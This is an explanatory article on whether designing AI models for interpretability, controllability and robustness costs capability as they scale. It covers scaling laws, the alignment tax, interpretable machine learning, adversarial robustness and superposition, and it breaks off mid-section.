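# Does designing AI models for safety trade off against scaling them?

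## What is supposed to trade off against what?

The supposed trade-off between safety and scaling concerns AI models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have improved these models mainly by scaling them, which means building larger models and training them on more text, using more computation. Many people believe that a model designed so that humans can understand or control it must lose some of that improvement. Others think it would lose little or none.

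Researchers design for safety at every stage of building a model. They have changed the architecture so that its inner workings are simpler or carry labels, filtered the training text, trained finished models to refuse dangerous requests, and tried to keep the reasoning a model writes before its answer readable to an overseer. Any of these changes might make a model less capable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) says that people usually treat the opacity of the best systems as "the price of progress". The paper, which comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, rejects that view. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the same words for different claims.

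### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all predictions and measured in units called nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95 nats.

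Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training, when most safety training happens, turns it into an assistant. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual post-training sequence as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on preferences, which pushes the model towards answers that people rate higher. The best-known version of this second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

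Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and a simple approximation covers it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reasoned that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so four more. Compute is therefore about six times parameters times tokens:

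C ≈ 6PD

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this approximation with a fuller count of operations for six model sizes between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the approximation. For their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the approximation gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

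A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from these quantities. The one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, often called the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A/P^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the shortfall from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the shortfall from training for a finite number of steps on finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data and found the published constants wrong, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2085 and b = 0.366. For Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats, of which 0.16 comes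 from the limits of size and data and the rest is E.

### Comparing two designs fairly

A researcher with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues compared these options using IsoFLOP ("equal compute") curves. At each of nine compute budgets, they trained models of many sizes, adjusting the number of tokens to keep total compute constant. Plotting loss against model size gives a valley at each budget, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised that, with ten times as much compute, a model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much data.

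DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. The main change was to split that compute differently, with a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

If the ordinary model has a poor ratio of parameters to training tokens, comparing it with a safety design can hide a real performance penalty. If the safety design has the poor ratio, the comparison can show a penalty that doesn't exist. A fair test trains both designs at several sizes under each compute budget and compares the lowest loss each one reaches. It also counts the compute used by the safety design's extra components. If an extra module takes 10% more arithmetic per token, the model must train on fewer tokens or have fewer parameters elsewhere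 to stay within the same budget.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the original analysis were ambiguous, by as much as 15.2% for some models, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count one uses. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately train small models for far longer because small models are cheap to run. These developers also care about the cost of running a model, which an IsoFLOP comparison leaves out because it equalizes only training compute. Such a comparison would show no penalty for a safety design that trained efficiently but ran slowly.

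### Understanding a model and controlling it

Interpretability is the degree to which people can correctly explain how a model produces its outputs. A convincing explanation can still be incorrect. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) gives the example of SHAP, a popular tool that assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for a decision. A developer can rig a model so that SHAP attributes a decision to harmless features when it actually depends on sensitive attributes.

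SHAP is a post-hoc interpretability method, which means it explains an already trained model that wasn't designed to be explainable. Madsen and colleagues list weaknesses of such methods. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. A model's written reasoning can be plausible but unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. With inherent interpretability, the designer instead imposes structure during training so that people can read explanations from the model's own computation.

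Superposition gives a mechanical reason to expect such structure to have a drawback. A layer with 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Ordinary networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to pack in more features than they have dimensions, so a single neuron may serve several unrelated features. (Sengupta and colleagues caution that neurons can come to serve several features for other reasons too.) If networks rely on this packing to fit so many features into a limited space, a design that forbids it leaves room for fewer. The argument doesn't establish how many fewer, or whether the lost features would have been useful.

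Controllability is the degree to which people can reliably direct, correct or restrict what a model does. Means of control include post-training and steering, in which an operator changes the model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs.

Developers can have either understanding or control of a model without the other, though people often speak of the two as one property. RLHF gives control without understanding. A developer can train a model to decline requests for help with weapons and confirm that it declines, yet know no more than before about the computation that leads to the refusal. Sengupta and colleagues criticize RLHF in general for improving outputs while leaving the internal logic as it was.

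Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model built by Madsen and colleagues, is an example of the opposite case, in which knowing exactly what a concept does is not enough to switch it off cleanly. Each named concept in the model raises or lowers the score of each possible next token by an amount that anyone can calculate exactly. Subtracting the contribution of the concept for academic and commercial publishing lowers the scores of publishing words, as intended. But that contribution is negative for some tokens, so subtracting it raises their scores and makes unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Subtracting only the positive contributions fixed this.

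### Four different claims

Picture a graph with training compute along the bottom and loss up the side. Two curves fall from left to right, one for ordinary models and one for models with some safety design. People who say that safety trades off against scaling may mean any of the following:

1. At equal compute, the safety design is less capable. Its curve lies above the other.
2. For equal capability, the safety design needs more compute. Its curve lies to the right of the other.
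3. The cost of the safety design grows with scale. The curves move apart towards the right of the graph.
4. Scale itself makes models harder to understand or control, whatever their design. This concerns a single curve, and what happens to interpretability or control as one moves along it.

Lower capability at equal compute and higher compute at equal capability are two ways to measure the same gap, but a gap that looks trivial by one measure can look alarming by the other. The claim that the gap grows with scale is separate. If designing for safety required 20% more compute at every model size, there would be a tradeoff, but it would not get worse as models grew.

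The claim that models become harder to understand as they grow is even further from the question of whether safety designs hinder scaling. It could be true of ordinary models even if safety designs didn't hinder scaling, which would be a reason to adopt those designs. Safety designs could also hinder scaling even if the claim were false.

Authors easily slip from one of these claims to another. Sengupta and colleagues write that interpretability constraints trade off against a model's raw capacity, and a little later that such constraints may give transparent models "without sacrificing capability". Both could be right if the constraint lowers the capacity of a network of a given size and some extra compute makes up the difference, but they don't say how much compute that would take.

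### The alignment tax

The supposed trade-off is usually called the alignment tax. The EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned (acting as people intend), relative to an unaligned one. The entry lists sources including a 2017 page by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the added development time that aligning a very general AI would require, an April 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. It credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or making other algorithms easier to align.

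Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the money, computation and staff time that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. Leike guessed that the development cost of InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost, and thought most of that cost did not depend on model size. If so, the development tax becomes a smaller share of the total cost as models get larger and more expensive.

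Leike also proposed expressing a performance tax as compute. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at run time to get back to the old score, the tax is T%. Always generating two answers and keeping the better one is a 100% tax. Leike put the tax for generating four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but a reader on the forum LessWrong corrected his arithmetic. The other nine tenths of the tasks still take the normal amount of computation, so the total is 130% and the tax is 30%. The tax can also be negative, since some fine-tuning raises benchmark scores.

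Sun and colleagues define the performance tax as the pretrained model's score minus the same model's score after safety training. This works only for post-training. When a safety design shapes pretraining, there is no earlier model to compare against, so researchers have to train an ordinary model with equal compute. In both cases, the difference in scores means little without a statement of how much safety the method added. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, defines the capability cost as what a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target, which at least allows a comparison between model sizes.

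### From a loss gap to a compute gap

Suppose loss falls as compute to the power −0.06. That is the exponent which Madsen and colleagues fitted to their ordinary next-token models, and it is typical: in a survey of the literature in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a pure power law get an exponent near 0.05. If a safety design raises loss by a fraction g, the compute needed to recover it is larger by a factor of

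(1 + g)^(1/0.06)

which is (1 + g) to the power 16.7. That large power does all the damage. A loss 1% higher costs about 18% more compute to recover, 5% costs about 2.3 times as much, and 10% about 4.9 times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same fact from the other side: with exponents this small, large multiples of compute buy only modest reductions in loss.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported that a model's shape hardly affects performance, and gave as an example a shallow, wide model whose loss came within 3% of a much deeper one's. At their compute exponent of 0.050, closing a full 3% gap would take about 80% more compute.

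The analysis so far ignores irreducible loss. A pure power law treats the whole loss as something that compute can remove, but most of it isn't. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) corrects this by showing that, under the Chinchilla law, only the loss above the irreducible floor, L − E, falls as a power of compute, with exponent ab/(a + b). With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, that exponent is about 0.18. This is larger than the exponent in the pure power law, but it applies only to L − E, which is a small part of the loss. The last column of the table assumes that the safety design increases L − E by the same proportion at every compute budget.

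| Loss gap | Extra compute factor, exponent 0.06 | Exponent 0.05 | With irreducible loss, at Chinchilla's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 | 1.22 | about 1.9 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.7 | about 15 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 6.7 | nearly 100 |

The last column is a rough calculation from fitted constants. The standard error on E alone is 0.03 nats, about a fifth of the reducible part. Still, the local exponent clearly falls with scale. The same constants give about 0.05 at 10²⁰ operations, roughly the size of a research experiment, so the simple conversion works well there. At Chinchilla's scale, the local exponent is about 0.014. The 18% figure for a 1% gap is therefore reasonable for small models but too low for large ones.

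Under a pure power law, if a safety design has the same exponent as the ordinary model but slightly higher loss, the multiple of compute it needs to match the ordinary model is the same at every scale. This is a fixed offset. If its exponent is even slightly worse, the penalty grows, because that multiple increases as a power of compute. For example, a design with an exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.06 that starts out needing 18% more compute would need about 2.2 times as much after a thousandfold increase in scale. Growing penalties do exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates the compute wasted by following the allocation rule of Kaplan and colleagues when the Chinchilla law is true, and finds that at large budgets the waste factor approximately follows a power law in compute.

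Whether a gap is constant also depends on the unit. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, closing a gap of 0.02 nats in loss takes about 17% more compute at 10²⁰ operations and more than double the compute at Chinchilla's scale. Anyone who reports a constant gap therefore needs to specify whether it is constant in loss or in compute.

Canale uses yet another test. He models the effort needed to hold a safety target as a power of model size and asks whether it grows faster than a budget proportional to size. If the exponent is below 1, effort rises with model size but takes a shrinking share of the budget. He also proves that if total effort is a sum of several power laws, the steepest one may be negligible at small sizes and dominate at large ones, in which case a curve fitted to small models will underestimate how fast effort eventually grows.

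## Does accuracy trade off against interpretability in machine learning generally?

The belief that understandable models must predict worse is older than language models. It comes from statistics, and from machine learning on much smaller problems such as predicting who will repay a loan. Training models for these problems takes little compute, so researchers can compare many methods on many data sets. The results are useful evidence about whether an interpretable design is less capable than an ordinary one, but weak evidence about whether any gap grows with scale.

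### Where the belief comes from

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. By Breiman's estimate, 98% assume that a simple process such as a linear equation produced the data, and then estimate its constants. The rest, including Breiman, treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well.

Breiman's main evidence on interpretability came from decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the input. Breiman graded them A+ for interpretability because they are easy to follow, but B for prediction. A random forest grows about a hundred slightly different trees on the same data and takes the majority vote of their predictions. Breiman gave forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. The table shows the percentage of test cases that each method got wrong on five of Breiman's ten data sets.

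| Data set | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, an approach now called post-hoc interpretability.

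DARPA, the research agency of the US military, published the best-known illustration of the belief that more interpretable models are less accurate. Its August 2016 call for proposals for the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme included a chart of learning methods in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The chart was not based on data, and neither axis had units.

### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is a myth

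That criticism of the chart comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She wrote that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. But she doesn't claim that an interpretable model can always match one.

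Her first premise is that people compare interpretable and complex models badly. CART, the standard algorithm for growing decision trees, dates from 1984, so comparing it with a deep neural network from 2018 measures three decades of progress in algorithms as well as the effect of interpretability on accuracy. One can also create an artificial trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops.

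She then claims that simple classifiers usually do about as well as deep networks or random forests on structured data, once someone has prepared the columns properly. Structured data here means tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests.

Rudin also thinks a fixed data set is the wrong test, because in practice people study a model, notice mistakes in the data, fix them and train again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Her team gained more accuracy by reading interpretable models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen.

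Her last premise is that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute for using an interpretable model. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so the explanations used in practice must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model of three rules that performs about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is limited evidence because experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys,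 so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best model a computer could learn. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. The organizers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but according to Rudin the interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize.

Simple models can be expensive to find. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes

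(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Problems of this kind are computationally hard in the worst case, although CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute by ruling out most candidates without trying them. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computation and more expert time. In Leike's terms she is denying a performance tax and conceding a development tax.

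*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but concedes that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially in extremely small models. A sparse model has few rules or few nonzero coefficients. The argument that the trade-off is a "myth" therefore depends on counting models as interpretable even when they are not especially small. It does not assure designers that they can make a model very sparse without losing accuracy.

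### When a simple, accurate model exists

Rudin's explanation for why simple models do so well rests on the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and Breiman found that many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the best. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from different starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

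Breiman took this as a warning against believing any single model's explanation of the data. Rudin concluded instead that if there are very many good models, some of them are probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this hunch into theorems. They define the Rashomon set as all the models in some class whose training loss is within a small tolerance θ of the best one:

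loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in this set. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them are good, and the simple class has 526 models drawn from it at random. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. After also allowing for chance variation in the training data, the best simple model will be close to the best complex one with 99% probability. If only 0.1% of the complex models are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models to reach the same probability.

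Nobody forms a class of simple models by random sampling, as the paper points out, so another of its theorems replaces the sampling with two conditions. A small change to a model must make only a small change to its loss, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. If both hold, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. The result depends mainly on the second condition, which assumes that simple models can imitate complex ones. That is what people doubt for images and text. The paper concedes that most of its conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data that people use. As a practical guide, it suggests that if several quite different algorithms score about the same on a data set, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

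*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that these sets are so often large because outcomes are partly random. Whether someone commits a crime in the next two years, for example, depends partly on events that no data set records. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, its measured error rises to 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data. An analyst who checks on held-out data will notice this and move to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the candidates are good. Experiments on 19 data sets confirmed that this share, called the Rashomon ratio, is larger in simpler classes. The paper also cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real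 data sets are wrong.

### What direct comparisons have found

Most comparisons find that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy, though there is a sizeable minority of exceptions. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of data sets. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, researchers described a comparison on nearly 100 benchmark data sets, in which a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks from pharmaceutical research, in which opaque combinations of models were more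 accurate than single decision trees and rule lists, but by a limited margin.

The exceptions are partly predictable. Some of the best interpretable models for tables are generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₚ(xₚ)

A generalized additive model (GAM) sums a separate curve for each input, so a person can plot each curve and see, for instance, how predicted risk changes with age. But no sum of separate curves can represent an outcome that depends on whether two inputs agree. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that GAMs lose performance where complicated interactions dominate, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. It also notes that gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones,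 generally beat deep networks on tabular data. A study that compares an interpretable model only with a neural network may therefore be using the weaker baseline.

Interpretability can trade off against training time instead of accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, using more than 700,000 training runs. On problems where the answer is a number, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs with curves learned by boosting, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. On yes-or-no problems, no method was consistently best. Methods that explicitly aim for sparsity took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". The study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy a black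 box would have added.

All of these studies assume that the supposedly interpretable models are easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this assumption on people in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They trained two interpretable and two black-box models for each of two tasks, finding students at risk of failing and estimating house prices. Participants saw the profile of a student or a house and had to predict the model's output or name the feature that most affected it.

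The difference between interpretable models and black boxes was not statistically significant, and people working with black boxes got the best scores on both tasks. People who saw a decision tree tended to name the question at the top as the most important feature, whether or not it was. The two kinds of model had similar ordinary accuracy. Black boxes did better only on a measure suited to a limited budget, which counts how many of the top-ranked quarter of cases were correct.

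The experiment measured whether people can anticipate what a model does. Bell and colleagues stress that users may manage this without knowing how the model works. An auditor checking a model's computation for something hidden does need to know how it works, and a diagram that confuses a casual user might still serve an auditor well. Even so, the experiment is a reason to test whether a type of model is interpretable rather than assume it.

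### Why images and text are different

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, does not extend the argument to every problem. She separates noisy problems from those where the input settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She argues that complicated models have nothing extra to find on noisy problems, while very complex networks dominate on problems like vision and language. Breiman's table fits this distinction rather well. The forest's advantage was about one point on diabetes, where the outcome is uncertain, and nine to eleven points on letters and digits, where a careful reader would rarely be in doubt.

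Rudin classes language as non-noisy, which is only partly right for a language model. Predicting the next token is very noisy, and most of a large model's loss is irreducible. If noise were enough to guarantee good simple models, there should be simple language models that rival the large ones.

This doesn't follow, for two reasons. First, noise favours simple models by making limited training data misleading, and that effect fades as data accumulates. In the bound that Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove, the part due to noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the effect is small for a model trained on over a trillion tokens. Second, the Rashomon set looks large only because we ignore differences in performance within the tolerance θ. A hospital may not care whether a model is 1% less accurate than the best, but the developer of a large language model does care,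 because closing even a 1% gap in loss takes so much compute.

Images and text also lack meaningful columns. Nobody can interpret a rule about a single pixel, and Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense at that level. She suggests building in a form of reasoning that suits the domain. Chen, Li and colleagues added a final layer to image classifiers that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But an ordinary deep network beneath the new layer still determines what counts as similar, so people can read only the last step of the reasoning. Concept bottlenecks in language models, which route predictions through named concepts, raise the same issue.

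### Readable features need a push

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no amount of data alone can guarantee that a network will learn disentangled features. These are human-readable features in which each internal number tracks one independent cause of variation, such as an object's colour or position.

A small case shows why. Suppose that images depend on two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following the standard bell curve. Now define

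u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The two new features are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A model that stores u₁ and u₂ can undo the mixing when it generates an image, so it produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities. No one can tell from unlabelled images, however many there are, which pair is the "real" one. The general theorem is that two or more independent factors can always be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new feature depends on every original factor while the distribution stays the same.

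Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods of the time and found that they could not identify the well-disentangled ones without some labels. Researchers can get around the theorem by supplementing the raw data with labels or with assumptions about the form of the factors.

The theorem doesn't imply that interpretable models must be less accurate, though it is sometimes taken as bad news for interpretability. The scrambled and unscrambled versions fit the data equally well. They form a kind of Rashomon set that includes the readable model, and the difficulty is selecting it. In this idealized setting, a designer who supplies the right labels or assumptions loses no accuracy. Accuracy falls when the assumptions are wrong, or when the network lacks the room to keep its features separate, a problem known as superposition.

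*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, by the blogger hisku, describes two main ways designers can add structure to a model. They can restrict the architecture, for example by allowing only a few neurons to be active at once. This guarantees the structure but may exclude useful solutions, and the designer may learn how much it reduces performance only after training. Or they can add a penalty to the loss, which leaves the model more freedom but makes it easier to satisfy the penalty without becoming interpretable. For example, a neuron that fires for exactly one arbitrary type of token would satisfy a penalty on mixing features but still mean nothing to a person.

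### Robustness in image classifiers

Robustness, another safety property, is also said to trade off against accuracy, and researchers have measured this trade-off closely over several years. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly when the attacker picks the worst change within a set limit. The usual defence, adversarial training, finds such changes during training and teaches the network to label the changed pictures correctly.

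Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that this defence can have an unavoidable price. They imagined a task with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature is strong and matches the class 95% of the time. A great many others are weak: each is mostly random but leans very slightly towards the correct class. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% accuracy, because the randomness cancels out. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by a tiny amount can reverse all the leanings at once. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature resists the attack and stays at 95%. They proved that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

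(p / (1 − p)) × δ

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p at 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on untouched inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data wouldn't help, since the conflict lies in the task itself.

The same researchers found that adversarial training had an unexpected benefit. A plot of how sensitive an ordinary network's loss is to each pixel looks like noise to a person, but the plot for an adversarially trained network follows edges and other visible parts of the object. Giving up the weak features lowered accuracy somewhat but made the network's behaviour easier to interpret, so two safety properties, robustness and interpretability, improved together.

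Real images are less clear-cut than the imagined task, and part of the measured gap comes from too little data. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 50,000 for training. They labelled the new pictures with an ordinary classifier, then trained a robust classifier on all the images. Its robust accuracy was more than five points above the previous best.

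Model size matters too. Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), considered a network that fits n noisy examples, each with d dimensions. About n parameters are enough to fit them somehow. To fit them smoothly, so that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output, takes about n × d. With fewer parameters, p, the network's sensitivity must be at least of the order of

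√(nd / p)

For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per picture, n × d is about 150 million. That probably overstates the requirement, since real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition. A large network can be smooth, but ordinary training may not make it so. Even so, the theorem reverses the usual worry about scale, because it implies that robustness becomes possible only when a model is large enough.

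Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to robust accuracy and used them to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Their classifier reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks, three points above the previous best, with less training compute. It labeled roughly 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers exceed 99%. More compute should slowly narrow the remaining gap, but their fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy. They found that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some of the attacks alter a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

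## Do ordinary language models become harder to understand as they grow?

Developers train almost all large language models without considering whether people will be able to interpret them, so anyone who wants to understand a model has to study it after training. Many researchers expect this to get harder as models grow. Larger models contain more knowledge and have more parts, and on one theory the packing of features that makes them hard to interpret also makes them better. Other researchers expect larger models to be easier to interpret.

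### How superposition could drive the gains from scale

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition helps explain why loss falls so regularly as models get wider. A model's width is the number of dimensions in the activations it passes from layer to layer.

They worked the idea out in a toy model. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for every feature that might be present. Most of the numbers are zero, because feature i appears only with probability pᵢ, and some features are much more common than others. The model has to squeeze the list into just m numbers, h, and then recover it:

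h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

The matrix W gives each feature a direction in m-dimensional space, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between y and x.

Without superposition, a model of width m does best by giving each of the m most common features its own perpendicular direction and dropping the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the combined frequency of the dropped features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, a power law like that of word frequencies, and there are infinitely many features, the loss falls only as 1/m^(α−1). When α is 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by 13%.

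With strong superposition, the model keeps every feature and lets the directions overlap. An active feature then leaks slightly into the readings of the others. Geometry limits how small the leaks can be. Among ν directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more, which is about 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m. Doubling the width halves it, and this holds for a wide range of feature frequencies.

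Liu and colleagues could move the toy model between these two regimes by changing weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks a network's weights. With ordinary decay, the model dropped rare features. It kept them when the researchers reversed decay so that training pulled every feature's vector towards a standard length. In tests with 10,240 features and three quite different patterns of feature frequency, strong superposition gave a loss that fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width in all three cases. The loss was also lower than under weak superposition at the same width.

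In this toy model, banning superposition therefore raises the loss by a larger factor as the model gets wider. At α = 1.2, the ratio of the loss without superposition to the loss with it grows as m^0.8, so each doubling of the width m multiplies the ratio by about 1.7.

To test the theory on real models, Liu and colleagues examined four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of ±0.04 in the exponent. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88.

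The fit is good, but it doesn't establish that superposition causes the scaling. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens cannot fit at right angles into a few thousand dimensions, so token directions had to overlap in these models. That overlap is weak evidence about how the middle layers represent abstract concepts. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. They did not run the direct test, which would be to train a language model with superposition suppressed and see whether it scaled worse. They also mention a rival toy model in which the 1/m rule arises from averaging over noisy parameters, though they think it applies mainly to models with more parameters than their data require.

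*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to several features without superposition.

### Why larger models might be clearer

The same geometry can support the opposite conclusion. By the 1/√m rule, two features typically overlap by about 1/32 in a model of width 1,024 and 1/64 in one of width 4,096. The number of directions that can all stay that close to perpendicular also rises, roughly as m²/2, from about half a million to more than eight million. If both models represented the same features, the larger one would do so with less interference.

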